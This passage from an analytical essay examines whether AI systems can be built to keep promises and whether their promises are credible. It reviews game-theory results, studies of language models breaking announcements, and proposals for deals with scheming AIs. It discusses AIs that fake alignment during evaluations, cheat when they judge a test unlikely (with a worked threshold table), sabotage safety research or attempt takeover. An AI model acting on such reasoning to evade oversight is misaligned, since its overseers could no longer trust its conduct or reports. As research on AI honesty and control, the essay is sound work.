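| **Player defects** | 3 − 2κ | 1 |

Cooperating is better in both columns when κ is above one half. If the stable κ equals σ, people cooperate only where σ is above one half, and comparing material payoffs gives the same threshold. Suppose a few defectors appear in a population of cooperators. The defectors meet each other with probability σ and cooperators otherwise, so they average 1 + 2(1 − σ), while the cooperators get 2. The defectors average 1.8 and die out when σ is 0.6, but they average 2.2 and spread when σ is 0.4.

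An index of one half is high. Binmore notes that full cousins have a one in eight chance of sharing any particular gene. If people played this game only with cousins and inherited their preferences genetically, the index κ would be about 1/8 and everyone would defect. But in a game where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by *b*, homo moralis cooperates when κ exceeds 1/*b*, so cousins would cooperate if *b* were above 8.

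Altruism left both equilibria of the Hi-Lo game in place, but this kind of morality can remove the Low one. Someone with a κ above one half chooses High even when the other player chooses Low, because High then gives them a utility of 2κ, which is more than the 1 they would get from Low.

Alger and Weibull's formal results assume that two people meet in symmetric roles and that the matching process does not depend on what they choose. The theorem that the favoured type is stable requires that type to have a single best reply to every choice the other person might make. Alger and Weibull also say that pure selfishness loses out whenever payoffs depend on the other's action and the index is positive. That is too strong for the prisoner's dilemma. With an index of 0.25, homo moralis and a selfish person both defect, so they earn the same and selection favours neither.

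As evidence, Alger and Weibull point out that homo moralis would give money away in some experiments, might reject low ultimatum offers, and would contribute more to a public good than a purely self-interested player would. That fits first-round behaviour but doesn't explain why contributions fall in later rounds, because when cooperating costs the same whatever others do, homo moralis either always cooperates or always defects.

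The theory does give one answer to Binmore's question about why internal commitment would be stable. This answer doesn't rely on reading anyone's character, and it applies to designers too. If many designers copy one another's agents, or if one designer's agents deal mostly with each other, a faithful agent that cooperates with everyone can earn more than a selfish one, even when nobody can tell them apart. In Adam and Eve's game, a faithful agent's chance of meeting another faithful agent must exceed a selfish agent's chance of meeting a faithful one by more than one half. If two designers build their agents independently and the agents meet only once, faithful agents don't get this advantage, and the outcome depends on how well the agents can read each other and how hard it is to fool them.

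## How a fidelity term is put into an AI, and what tests show

In a formal model, a designer can add a fidelity term by subtracting *c* from the utility of every outcome in which the agent has broken its word. But a modern AI system is a neural network, a set of millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. It has no table of utilities to edit, and nobody can identify a number that represents its attitude to promises.

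Designers therefore have to work through training. They can add a term to the reward of an agent that learns by trial and error, train a language model on examples of choices that maximize a particular utility function, or write a description of the behaviour they want and train the model to follow it.

### Rewards and preferences

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries out actions, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that brought high rewards. A designer can subtract 5 from the reward whenever the agent breaks a promise. This penalty has the same form as a fidelity term of 5, but the reward shapes the agent only during training. Training produces a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation, and very different policies can earn the same reward.

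Suppose an agent trains as the promisor in games where cheating gains it between 1 and 4. If it weighs that gain against a fixed penalty of 5 for breaking a promise, it keeps every promise. So does an agent that always helps its partner, promise or no promise, and so does one that always picks the first option, if the designer always listed keeping the promise first. All three earn the highest possible reward. To tell them apart, the designer has to change the games by offering a gain of 6, leaving out the promise or reversing the order of the options.

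Binmore proposed the same test to economists when he asked whether a utility function fitted to one set of choices predicts choices in new situations. The test is easier to run on machines than on people, because an experimenter can have the same agent play thousands of games and erase its memory between them.

### Terms added to the reward

In one of the earlier attempts, Hughes and colleagues (2018) gave learning agents a version of inequity aversion, borrowed from the economists Fehr and Schmidt, with one weight for being behind and another for being ahead. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with two later ones in a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs are each 3 lower than Adam and Eve's, then rescales the payoffs without changing their order.

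| Method | What changes the agents' rewards | Original payoffs | Rescaled payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | fixed weights on the gap between rewards | little cooperation | little cooperation |
| LIO | payments to others, whose size each agent learns | high cooperation | cooperation breaks down |
| DRIVE | differences between the agents' rewards | high cooperation | high cooperation |

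Altmann and colleagues attribute the failures to incentives that must be tuned to the size of the payoffs. That fits LIO, which learned how large an incentive to give at one payoff scale and kept giving the same amount at another. It doesn't explain why inequity aversion failed. Its fixed weights multiply the gap between rewards, so the penalty grows with the payoffs, and the method failed even before the payoffs were rescaled. Inequity aversion probably failed because it leaves mutual defection as an equilibrium, so agents that start out defecting have no reason to stop.

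The scaling problem is easiest to see in MATE, a method in which agents pass each other tokens that count as a fixed reward *x*. According to Altmann and colleagues, cooperation requires *x* to be at least *P* − *S* and at least a third of *T* − *R*. In Adam and Eve's game, a token worth 1 is enough, which is the value MATE originally used. If every payoff is ten times as large, the token has to be worth 10. A fixed fidelity cost fails in the same way when payoffs grow.

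DRIVE avoids the problem by never using a fixed amount. An agent that does at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbour. The neighbour subtracts the reported reward from its own recent average and sends back the difference. DRIVE adds this difference to the first agent's reward and subtracts it from the neighbour's. Suppose Adam defects against Eve and reports a reward of 3. If Eve's average is 0, she sends back −3, so he ends up with 0 and she ends up with 3. With two agents, a defector's adjusted reward always equals its partner's average, however large its original reward was. If Eve's average were still 2 from earlier cooperation, Adam would get no more by defecting than by cooperating.

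Altmann and colleagues prove that these incentives favour mutual cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma and survive rescaling, though they don't claim that learning will always lead to cooperation. The method also needs every agent to take part, including one that has just profited by defecting. A designer who runs the whole training process can arrange this, but one who builds only a single agent might prefer to leave out the reporting step.

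### Moral rewards for a language model

Language models first learn to continue text from large amounts of writing. Developers then *fine-tune* them, training them further on a narrower task. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) used reinforcement learning to fine-tune Gemma2-2b-it, a small Google model, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They based the rewards on moral philosophy instead of people's ratings of the model's answers. The *deontological* reward, named after the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results, was −3 for defecting on an opponent who had cooperated and 0 otherwise. The *utilitarian* reward was the sum of both players' payoffs.

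The deontological reward resembles conditional fidelity because it penalises defection only when the other player has cooperated, although nobody in the game promises anything. When it is the only reward, the game's payoffs have no effect, so raising the stakes cannot outweigh the penalty. If a designer instead added the same −3 to the payoffs, an agent that maximised the total would defect whenever the gain from defecting exceeded 3.

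Tennant and colleagues then tried the fine-tuned models on four other games. Some of the moral strategies carried over, and moral rewards also made a model give up a selfish strategy it had learned earlier. They consider the method a promising general way to align language models with human values.

Two of their results suggest that the models had learned something simpler than a moral preference. The model with the utilitarian reward kept cooperating whatever the payoffs were, whereas an agent that wanted the largest total would stop when cooperation lowered it. Its behaviour also changed when the researchers swapped the labels for the two actions, which should not matter to an agent that cares about outcomes. The model has only about two billion parameters, and a larger one might learn the underlying idea better.

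*MoralReason* (2025) tests more distant transfer. It uses reinforcement learning to reward a language model for reasoning in line with a chosen moral theory, then tests the model on dilemmas outside the training set. Training on duty-based ethics raised the model's agreement with that theory from 0.207 to 0.657, while its scores for utilitarian and virtue ethics fell to 0.265 and 0.079. Training on virtue ethics worked much less well. These scores measure what the model recommends in a described dilemma, where it has nothing to lose, so they provide little evidence about whether it would give up a payoff of its own to keep its word.

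### Choices computed from a utility function

A designer can also train a model on examples of the desired choices instead of using rewards. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They fine-tuned one copy on the choices of a selfish player and another on the choices of Alger and Weibull's homo moralis with a κ of 0.5, which gives equal weight to its own payoff and to the payoff it would get if the other player used the same strategy.

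Each copy learned from 400 examples of prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves first. Each example included the calculation as well as the answer. In one, the payoffs were 90 for defecting alone, 81 for mutual cooperation, 38 for mutual defection and 34 for cooperating alone. A selfish second player defects whatever the first player does, because 90 is more than 81 and 38 is more than 34. The first player assumes that 28 per cent of people repay cooperation and 11 per cent cooperate after a defection. Cooperating is then worth 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16 on average, and defecting is worth 43.72. The selfish player therefore cooperates when it moves first and defects when it moves second.

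Lu and colleagues tested the models on six versions of this game and six of a trust game, which works the same way but without the promise. They compared the models with 112 people who had played the same games in an earlier experiment. The table gives the percentage who made each choice.

| Choice | People | GPT-4o | Selfish copy | Kantian copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates when moving first | 30 | 97 | 100 | 98 |
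| Prisoner's dilemma: repays cooperation | 31 | 98 | 0 | 89 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates after a defection | 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Trust game: trusts the other player | 44 | 97 | 100 | 99 |
| Trust game: repays trust | 33 | 95 | 55 | 88 |

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs. OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini hardly ever cooperated in these two games, so behaviour before fine-tuning depends heavily on the model. Lu and colleagues also tried telling GPT-4o in the prompt to be selfish or moral, which changed its average behaviour but did not make it respond to the payoffs as either preference requires.

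The 400 examples clearly moved the models towards their targets, but the selfish copy's behaviour in two games is hard to reconcile. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, the second player has received a benefit and chooses between a larger payoff for cheating and a smaller one for repaying. A selfish player would cheat in both. The selfish copy always cheated in the prisoner's dilemma, which it had trained on, but repaid 55 per cent of the time in the trust game, which it had not. When repaying was worth 70, it repaid 36 per cent of the time if cheating was worth 80, but 82 per cent of the time if cheating was worth 90. In an ultimatum game, it rejected every offer of 15 points, which a selfish player would accept because rejecting left it with only 10.

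The Kantian copy also departs from its formula. With payoffs of 90, 55, 20 and 10, it predicted that 90 per cent of first players would cooperate. Cheating those players would gain it 0.9 × (90 − 55) = 31.5 on average. A pair would earn 2 × 55 = 110 if everyone repaid cooperation and 90 + 10 = 100 if everyone cheated when moving second, a difference of 10. At equal weights the formula therefore favours cheating, but the copy repaid cooperation every time.

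Lu and colleagues also fitted a utility function to each model's choices, with weights for inequity aversion and Kantian morality. They had built the Kantian training examples with a Kantian weight (κ) of 0.5 and no inequity aversion. The Kantian model's fitted κ was 0.41, close to the target, but its fitted β, the weight on dislike of being ahead, was 0.44. GPT-4o's β was 0.61 before fine-tuning, so the training seems to have reduced an existing tendency without removing it. Lu and colleagues warn that the fitted numbers summarise behaviour and do not reveal the model's true preferences.

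The models behaved differently even in settings quite unlike the training games. In a simulated market, two firms repeatedly set prices under a prompt that encouraged collusion. The original GPT-4o charged close to the monopoly price, the selfish copy charged less, and the Kantian copy charged the least. A designer could train fidelity the same way, computing the right answers from payoffs with *c* already subtracted. The examples would need to include gains from cheating both above and below *c*, and games in which nobody has promised anything. Otherwise the model might learn to always cooperate.

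### Rules written in words

Developers also train models on written descriptions of how they should behave. The best-known are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Lu and colleagues liken their method to *deliberative alignment*, introduced in 2024, in which a model learns from examples to reason about a written safety policy before it answers.

Unlike a number, a written rule can explain what counts as a commitment and who can release the model from it. But a rule such as "keep your commitments" doesn't set the strength of the fidelity term. Suppose a model has promised a user to finish a report by noon, then finds that it can do so only by opening files it has no permission to read. It opens the files if keeping promises ranks above everything else, but if the developer's document puts staying within its permissions first, it breaks the promise and tells the user. If the document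 doesn't rank the two, the outcome depends on the training examples, which the developer may have chosen without considering this case.

Models do not always act on an instruction as its author intended. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma after reading a one-line instruction, which in English was either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". Qwen3 235B and Grok 4.20 cooperated more under the selfish instruction than under the cooperative one, whatever the size of the payoffs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did so only when the payoffs were very small.

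Han and colleagues don't identify the cause, but some models may have misread the numbers. The payoffs were penalties of 6 each if both players chose Option A, 2 each if both chose Option B, and 0 for a player who chose A alone while the other got 10. Option A is therefore defection. A player who mistook the penalties for gains would still see a prisoner's dilemma, but with the options reversed, because B would earn 10 instead of 6 if the other player chose A, and 2 instead of 0 if the other player chose B. A selfish player making this mistake would choose B, and the experimenters would record it as cooperating. The results show that developers have to check the behaviour as well as the wording. They do not show that written specifications fail, because an instruction in a prompt is a weaker intervention than training on a specification.

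### Whether language models do what they announce

None of the training experiments so far involves a promise. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested promises with nine language models in six one-shot games for groups of three to five players. The games include the public goods game and the *diner's dilemma*, in which friends split a restaurant bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish. Each model read that it had publicly announced a particular choice, saw what the others had announced and then chose in private. Across all games, the models departed from their announcements 56.6 per cent of the time.

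Shi and colleagues gave the model every possible announcement in turn, so a player that ignored its own announcements would break them half the time in a game with two options and five times out of six in a game with six. Three of the games have two options and three have six, so if the games count equally, this player would break 66.7 per cent of its announcements. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini broke 66.7 per cent at every group size. The average model's rate was about ten percentage points below this baseline, and only the smaller of two Qwen models, which broke 29.4 per cent, kept most of its announcements.

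Many of the broken announcements did not make the group worse off. On average, models broke their announcements 72.9 per cent of the time when they could gain by it without making the group worse off, and 38.4 per cent of the time when gaining meant making the group worse off. The gap could reflect some concern for the others, but the two kinds of opportunity mostly arise in different games, so the difficulty of the games could explain part of it.

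The experiment is also a severe test of fidelity. The experimenters instructed each model to maximise its payout, so a model that kept its word when that lowered its payout was disobeying its instructions. The experimenters had also made the announcement on the model's behalf. They did this to give every model the same opportunities, and argued that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own. That is a guess, since people often feel less bound by promises that others make for them.

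A companion study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), removed this second difficulty. It let groups of five models make their own announcements in the same six games, repeated for ten rounds. Each model wrote a private plan before every round. All three models tested broke their announcements far more often in some games than in others. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in a game where the group's reward depends on the member who makes the least effort, but 61.9 per cent in one where somebody has to volunteer to bear a cost. Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2 to 98.6 per cent. GPT-5.2 broke 15.3 per cent in the least-effort game and 96.7 per cent in the diner's dilemma.

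A stable fidelity term should not vary this much, unless the gain from cheating varies just as much. The rates also mix different kinds of behaviour. In the diner's dilemma, Llama broke 98.4 per cent of its announcements by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. Because all five copies did this, each earned almost 3, the payoff when everyone orders cheaply. GPT-5.2 broke its word about as often but ordered the expensive dish every time, and each copy earned 2. A truster would gladly accept Llama's kind of unreliability, though neither model's announcements could be taken at face value.

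The change in the rate of broken announcements from round to round is more revealing. In the diner's dilemma, Claude broke every announcement in the first round, 6 per cent in the second, and between 12 and 28 per cent after that. In the public goods game, both Claude and GPT-5.2 broke nearly all their announcements in the first round and 10 per cent or fewer by the ninth. In the volunteering game, GPT-5.2 broke more announcements over time, rising from 10 per cent in the first round to between 33 and 38 per cent by the fifth. Fidelity should make a player keep its word from the start. Models that become honest after seeing how a round turned out have probably learned that honesty benefits them when partners remember, which would give them no reason to keep a promise in a single encounter.

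The two studies' findings seem to conflict on whether models know they are breaking their word. In the one-shot games, when models broke a promise, they usually did not acknowledge it in their written reasoning. In the repeated games, where break rates were highest, the private plan had already described the broken announcement more than 90 per cent of the time. But in the repeated-game study, each model had to write down its intended action and its intended announcement separately, which may have suggested that the two could differ. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written plan may not reflect how it reaches its choice.

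Adding a moral reason to a game does not reliably change the outcome either. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) placed repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games in situations where one choice was clearly the moral one. The models often did not make that choice, particularly when it lowered their payoff.

### Larger and smaller stakes

Both promise experiments kept the payoffs of each game fixed, so they can't show whether a model that passes up a small gain to keep its word would also pass up a large one. The best evidence about stakes comes from games without promises. Han and colleagues multiplied all the penalties in their prisoner's dilemma by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and had each model play ten rounds against a copy of itself. The table shows the lowest and highest rates of cooperation across the ten factors.

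| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

A player who cares only about the payoffs should play the same way when every payoff is multiplied by the same number, yet all five models changed their behavior. A player with a fixed concern for fairness or promises should cooperate less as the stakes grow. Grok did the opposite, mostly defecting when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperating when they were ordinary sizes. Only Qwen became less cooperative as the numbers rose, and only slightly. Most of the large changes happened at the low end, where the penalties were fractions such as 0.06. The models showed no common pattern between ordinary and very large numbers.

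This looks more like sensitivity to how the numbers are written than a trade-off between money and scruples. Lu and colleagues' results support this reading. They kept the numbers in the game the same but raised the value of each point from $0.50 to $50 and then to $5,000, and GPT-4o's choices did not change. The prompt's language also mattered in Han and colleagues' experiment, but the Arabic and Chinese versions told players to maximise a reward while listing penalties, so the effect of language is hard to separate from that of a confusing instruction.

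Higher stakes may reduce trust between models, which is a more familiar effect. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) reports investment games with low, medium and high budgets. Between the low and high budgets, one of the three baseline scores fell from 58.3 to 33.3 per cent, another fell from 79.2 to 70.8, and the third was 75.0 at both. These scores measure a model's willingness to rely on someone else, not whether it would keep its own word.

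An experiment on fidelity would have to vary both the promise and the stakes. In a five-player diner's dilemma with the payoffs that Shi and colleagues used, a player who has promised to order the cheap dish gains 3.8 by ordering the expensive one, because its enjoyment rises by 5 and its share of the bill by 1.2. An experimenter could run this game with and without the promise, at gains of 0.38, 3.8, 38 and 380. If a model orders the cheap dish equally often in both versions, the promise has no effect on it. If the promise makes the model order the cheap dish more often at 3.8 but not at 38, the model behaves as if breaking the promise carried a fixed penalty between those amounts. If the promise has this effect at every scale, either the penalty grows with the stakes or promises rank above them. Because of the effect that Han and colleagues found, the experimenter should also check that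 the model's choices stay the same when the same gain is written in different units, such as 380 cents and 3.8 dollars.

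## Whether a fidelity term makes an AI's promises credible

Suppose a developer ran this experiment and found that its model kept its promises at every scale. An outsider deciding whether to rely on the model would not have seen the experiment and might not believe the developer's account of it. A fidelity term can make an AI keep its promises, but those promises are credible only if other people have good reason to believe them.

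### Keeping a promise that nobody could predict

Building a fidelity term into some AIs gives the others no more reason to keep their word, so it doesn't answer the philosophers' question about agents whose utilities favour cheating.

For someone who wants a promise kept, though, the fidelity term covers cases that some of the philosophers' answers leave out. Functional decision theory, for example, may give a promisor a reason to keep his word if the truster predicted his choice correctly, but not if she was guessing or had no better option.

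*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes a young AI that people could still shut down. The AI asks them to let it grow into a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than they are. In return, it promises to spend a significant fraction of the universe's resources on a future that people would consider wonderful. The researchers think that two superintelligent AIs could make a bargain like this, because each could examine the other's mind and refuse to deal with a cheat. People can't examine an AI in this way. The grown AI could therefore conclude that they would have released it whether or not it was going to keep its promise, so it has no reason to keep it.

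An AI whose fidelity term subtracts 5 from its payoff when it breaks a promise would keep its word whenever it would gain less than 5 by cheating, no matter how the truster came to rely on it or whether anyone could find out. But if the truster cannot tell that the AI has this term, she may refuse to rely on it, and both then get 1, as they would without the term.

The truster doesn't need to care whether her game with such an AI still counts as a prisoner's dilemma. The MIRI researchers' case against relying on AI promises depends on what AIs will value and how much people can find out about those values, not on how the game is classified.

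### What the truster has to know

The truster needs to know how large the fidelity term is, not just that it exists. Suppose she thinks its size, *c*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. The chance that *c* exceeds the AI's gain from cheating, *g*, is then 1 − *g*/10. In the promise game she should rely on the AI when this chance is above one half, so *g* must be less than 5. If a broken promise would leave her with −9 instead of 0, she needs to be about 91 per cent sure, so *g* must be less than about 0.9. She would then refuse to rely on the AI even in the original game, where *g* is 1.

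She also has to estimate *g*, which is difficult if the AI can profit from a breach in ways she has not thought of. In MIRI's example, the AI would gain a significant fraction of the universe's resources by cheating. A fidelity term with an upper limit would probably be smaller than that gain, so she would need to know whether the term has one.

It may also be unclear who has made the promise. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and each copy normally doesn't know what the others have agreed to. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris propose paying untrustworthy AIs to cooperate. To let an AI know in one conversation about a deal it accepted in another, they suggest that the company could add a summary of the deal to later prompts, or train the AI on documents about it, which they think is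 probably the best option. Even if the other copies know about the deal, a fidelity term will make them comply only if it covers promises that a different copy made.

Further training can also change the fidelity term, so evidence about today's model may not apply to next year's. The MIRI researchers point out that most adults do not feel bound by promises they made at age four, and they think a superintelligence might regard its younger self's promises the same way.

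### Past conduct and imitation

Suppose an AI has kept its last hundred promises. A careless AI that broke one promise in twenty at random would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of doing this, so the record is strong evidence that the AI is not careless. But it is no evidence against the possibility that the AI has no fidelity term and wants people to go on dealing with it. Such an AI would also keep all hundred promises as long as future dealings were worth more to it than it could gain by cheating, and it would cheat once the gain was large enough.

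An imitator can also choose whom to deceive. The MIRI researchers imagine a used car, priced at $8,000, that is worth $10,000 to the buyer if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The buyer should pay only if the car is more than 80 per cent likely to work. Some salesmen are honest with mechanics but offer broken cars to customers who cannot tell the difference. An ordinary buyer therefore can't rely on a mechanic's good experience with such a salesman, and people whom an AI could fool couldn't rely on its honesty towards experts.

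There is some evidence that language models can imitate good values. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic produced a version of its model Claude with unwanted goals, to see whether it would hide them during safety tests. The model decided to "pretend to be aligned" until it had passed its evaluations. The experiment shows that a model can behave this way, but because the researchers gave it the unwanted goals on purpose, it doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce such a model.

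The obvious way to catch an imitator is to give it a chance to cheat when it thinks nobody is watching, but this works only if it doesn't suspect a test. Suppose real cheating would go undiscovered and gain the AI *g*, while cheating in a test would gain it nothing and lose it future dealings worth 20. If the AI thinks the chance of a test is *s*, it cheats when *g*(1 − *s*) > 20*s*.

| Gain from cheating | A selfish AI cheats if it thinks the chance of a test is below |
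|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 50 | 71% |

An AI that passes up small gains has therefore shown very little, since even a slight suspicion of being tested would make a selfish AI do the same. Passing up a large gain is better evidence, but a chance to gain a lot without anyone noticing is more likely to look like a test. Lukas Finnveden, in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* (2025), notes that developers already test AIs on all kinds of made-up scenarios and that AIs could reasonably distrust what people tell them. Frequent testing makes imitators behave well more often, which is useful, but it also makes their good behaviour less informative.

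### Training methods, audits and inspection

A developer could publish how it trained the AI to keep promises. Outsiders could then see what behaviour the developer rewarded and check whether the training examples included large gains from cheating. But a good imitator would have earned the same rewards as a faithful agent, so the method alone doesn't show which one the training produced.

The MIRI researchers doubt that training could produce a reliable fidelity term. They argue that human honour is an evolutionary shortcut. Keeping promises is useful mainly for its effect on reputation, but a general distaste for cheating was easier to evolve than an instinct to be honest only when reputation was at stake. They think *gradient descent*, the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers during training, is unlikely to find the same shortcut. They expect that training an AI on examples of kept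 deals would leave a superintelligence with a preference as far from keeping deals as people's love of ice cream is from reproductive success.

The first part of this argument is weak against a developer who deliberately trains for promise-keeping, since that developer isn't relying on training to produce the motive by accident. The second part is more serious, and the models in the previous section also behaved strangely in games they had not trained on. But those models were small or narrowly trained, and their mistakes don't show that more capable systems will make worse ones. The MIRI researchers accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, particularly if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people.

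Outside auditors could check that the company used the method it published, that customers use the same model the auditors tested, and that nobody has retrained it since. They could also test the model with temptations it has not encountered before. These checks would make it harder for a developer to exaggerate, but the AI might still recognise an audit and change its behaviour.

Inspecting the model's internals could in principle solve this problem. Researchers in *interpretability* try to work out what a network is computing from its internal activity. An imitator has to judge whether anyone would find out if it broke a promise, while an agent with a strong fidelity term keeps its word without needing to make that judgement. If inspectors could find that judgement and see that the AI's decision depended on it, they would have evidence that the AI was an imitator, which its good conduct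 would not show.

The inspection would have to be very accurate. Suppose only one AI in ten has a sufficient fidelity term, and the inspection classifies both kinds correctly nine times out of ten. Of a hundred AIs, it would pass nine of the ten with the term and nine of the ninety without it. An AI that passed would be only 50 per cent likely to have the term, which is the break-even point in the promise game. A truster who needs to be 91 per cent sure would have to think before the inspection that the AI is about 53 per cent likely to have it.

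Readings of an AI's mind can become less accurate once developers train models to pass them, as with the impostors in the designers' game. Faithful agents were stable in that game because readings were two-thirds accurate, and that accuracy has to hold for the trained models too. An AI could offer tools for reading its own mind, but the MIRI researchers reply that people could not check whether the tools worked. A less intelligent AI might be mistaken about how it will choose later, and a more intelligent one could probably deceive people.

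### When the developer is a party to the deal

The truster often gets her evidence about the AI from a company that benefits if she believes it. Suppose the company receives whatever its AI earns in the promise game. It then earns more if she relies on the AI, and most if the AI cheats her. The company therefore wants her to believe that the fidelity term is large whether or not it is, so its announcement is cheap talk.

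A company could also build in exceptions. An AI that negotiates for its developer might keep every promise except when the developer instructs it to break one. In tests without that instruction, the AI would appear faithful. The truster needs to know about the developer's power to override the AI as well as the AI's own values.

The company's liability is easier to arrange. If it had to pay the truster 2 whenever its AI cheated her, cheating would leave the company with 1 instead of 3, and it would prefer an AI that keeps its promises. The truster would end up with 2 either way, so she wouldn't have to know anything about the fidelity term. The remedy works only if she can prove the breach and the company can pay.

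The developer's position is different when it makes a deal with its own AI. It then has good reason to want an accurate estimate of the term, though it may still exaggerate to regulators or the public. It can also prevent others from making deals with the AI. According to *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a developer could train its AI to refuse offers from outsiders, or teach it false passwords so that outsiders could not prove who they were. (A *misaligned* AI has goals that conflict with what people want.)

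### The AI's grounds for trusting people

In many of the proposed deals, the AI is the truster. Stastny and his colleagues consider a *schemer*, an AI that secretly works against its developer while appearing to cooperate. In their main example, the AI shows its developer how it is dangerous, stops sabotaging safety research and reports the security flaws it knows about. In return, the company donates money to a foundation that will further the AI's interests. The AI could spend part of the money once the company had confirmed part of what the AI did, but Stastny and his colleagues expect the foundation to hold most of it for many years.

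The AI performs first and gets most of its reward later, and a fidelity term in the AI does nothing to make the company deliver it. The company also has an advantage in the negotiation, because it can keep what it learns while the AI, by default, will forget the conversation. An AI that admits to scheming may lose its chance to act and get nothing in return.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* adds that no laws protect AIs from fraud, and that developers select, in one way or another, everything their AIs have seen. An AI offered payment for confessing could reasonably suspect that the offer is another test. Like the human truster, it has to judge whether a promise is sincere when the other party controls nearly all the evidence.

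A higher payment can make up for some of this doubt. Suppose an AI gets 1 by staying silent and 0 by confessing without payment. It should confess if the chance of receiving a payment worth *G* is more than 1/*G*, which is 50 per cent when *G* is 2 and 10 per cent when *G* is 10. But Stastny and colleagues warn that implausibly high offers may be less credible. If an AI thought an offer of 2 was 60 per cent likely to be genuine and an offer of 10 only 8 per cent likely, it would accept the smaller offer and refuse the larger.

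Finnveden proposes three ways for companies to earn an AI's trust. They could avoid deceiving AIs about deals, even in experiments, while remaining free to deceive them in other tests. They could choose an *honesty string*, a specific piece of text that they include only in true messages, and block everyone else from using it. And they could compensate AIs that harmed their own interests by helping people, particularly AIs that people had deceived. He expects future technology to make it possible to find out what an AI did and what it deserves, so he wants companies to save the models and the relevant records.

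Forethought's draft turns these ideas into a policy for an imaginary company called MAGMA. The company would train its models to recognise a pair of honesty tags. It would log every use of the tags, publish a quarterly report on compliance, save the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of each model it deploys, and encourage employees to report violations. As an exception, the text models first learn from may contain false statements between the tags, so that models can see people discussing the tags. The company may also deceive some models between the tags in safety tests if it has trained them to expect this.

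MAGMA would state a general intention to compensate AIs "without significantly harming MAGMA's other interests", but would make no firm commitment until it had worked out the details. In the terms used for AIs, the company's own fidelity has a ceiling, and the AI isn't told how high it is. This caution may be sensible, but an AI relying on the policy would need to know what happens when compensation becomes expensive.

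An AI can't confirm that a company follows its published policy, because the AI may read about the policy only in data the company chose. Forethought suggests that advanced models may be able to distinguish real internet discussions from invented ones, or may think a company would be unlikely to fake them. Nobody knows how reliably models could tell the difference. A long public record of kept promises would be harder to fake than a policy announced shortly before the company asks an AI to confess.

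### Deals that don't depend on fidelity

A fidelity term matters less when people can check what an AI gives them in a trade. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* distinguishes what people can verify immediately, such as evidence that an AI has been scheming, from what they can verify only later. An AI's promise not to take over falls mostly in the second group. The post argues that previous writers underestimated how hard it is for AIs to make such promises credible.

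For some of them, the company can pay later. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* proposes that people commit to rewarding cooperative AIs after a rapid advance in AI, when it would be extremely easy to confirm that they had cooperated. Stastny and colleagues similarly want most of the money to stay with the foundation until people can investigate what the AI did. An AI that expects such an investigation has a selfish reason not to sabotage anything in the meantime.

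This does not work as well for takeover. An AI that succeeded in taking over would have little need for the money and nobody could investigate it, so the payment has to be worth more to it than the attempt. That may be possible for what Stastny and colleagues call *early* misaligned AIs, which have at most a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control over the future. Suppose an AI values complete control at 100. A 1 per cent chance of control is worth 1 to it, so it would do better to accept a payment worth 3 that it thinks is 40 per cent likely to arrive, which is worth 1.2 on average. With a 5 per cent chance of control, the attempt would be worth 5 and the AI would refuse the payment.

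A fidelity term could make up the difference. If the AI had already agreed to the deal and breaking its word lowered its utility by 4, a takeover attempt would be worth only 1, and the AI would wait for the payment. So the term only has to outweigh the part of the gain from a takeover that the payment doesn't cover, though people who want to rely on the term still have to estimate both amounts.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Making deals with early schemers* thinks the case for offering deals is extremely strong if there may be schemers that want only a limited amount, since satisfying them would take a tiny fraction of future resources. The LessWrong post raises problems for other cases. If capabilities rise suddenly, there may be little time between when people can control an AI without compensating it and when they can no longer offer it enough. A single company also cannot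 commit the rest of humanity to giving an AI a share of the distant future.

Alexa Pan, who studies deals with AIs at Redwood Research, says in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that AIs don't need inner experiences to make deals, only to act as if they can make them. That is plausible for deals in which people check the result and pay at once. If people have to rely on what an AI will do later, they need to know why it is acting as it does, since an AI that only imitates a deal-maker also acts as if it can keep a deal.

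### Giving AIs legal rights

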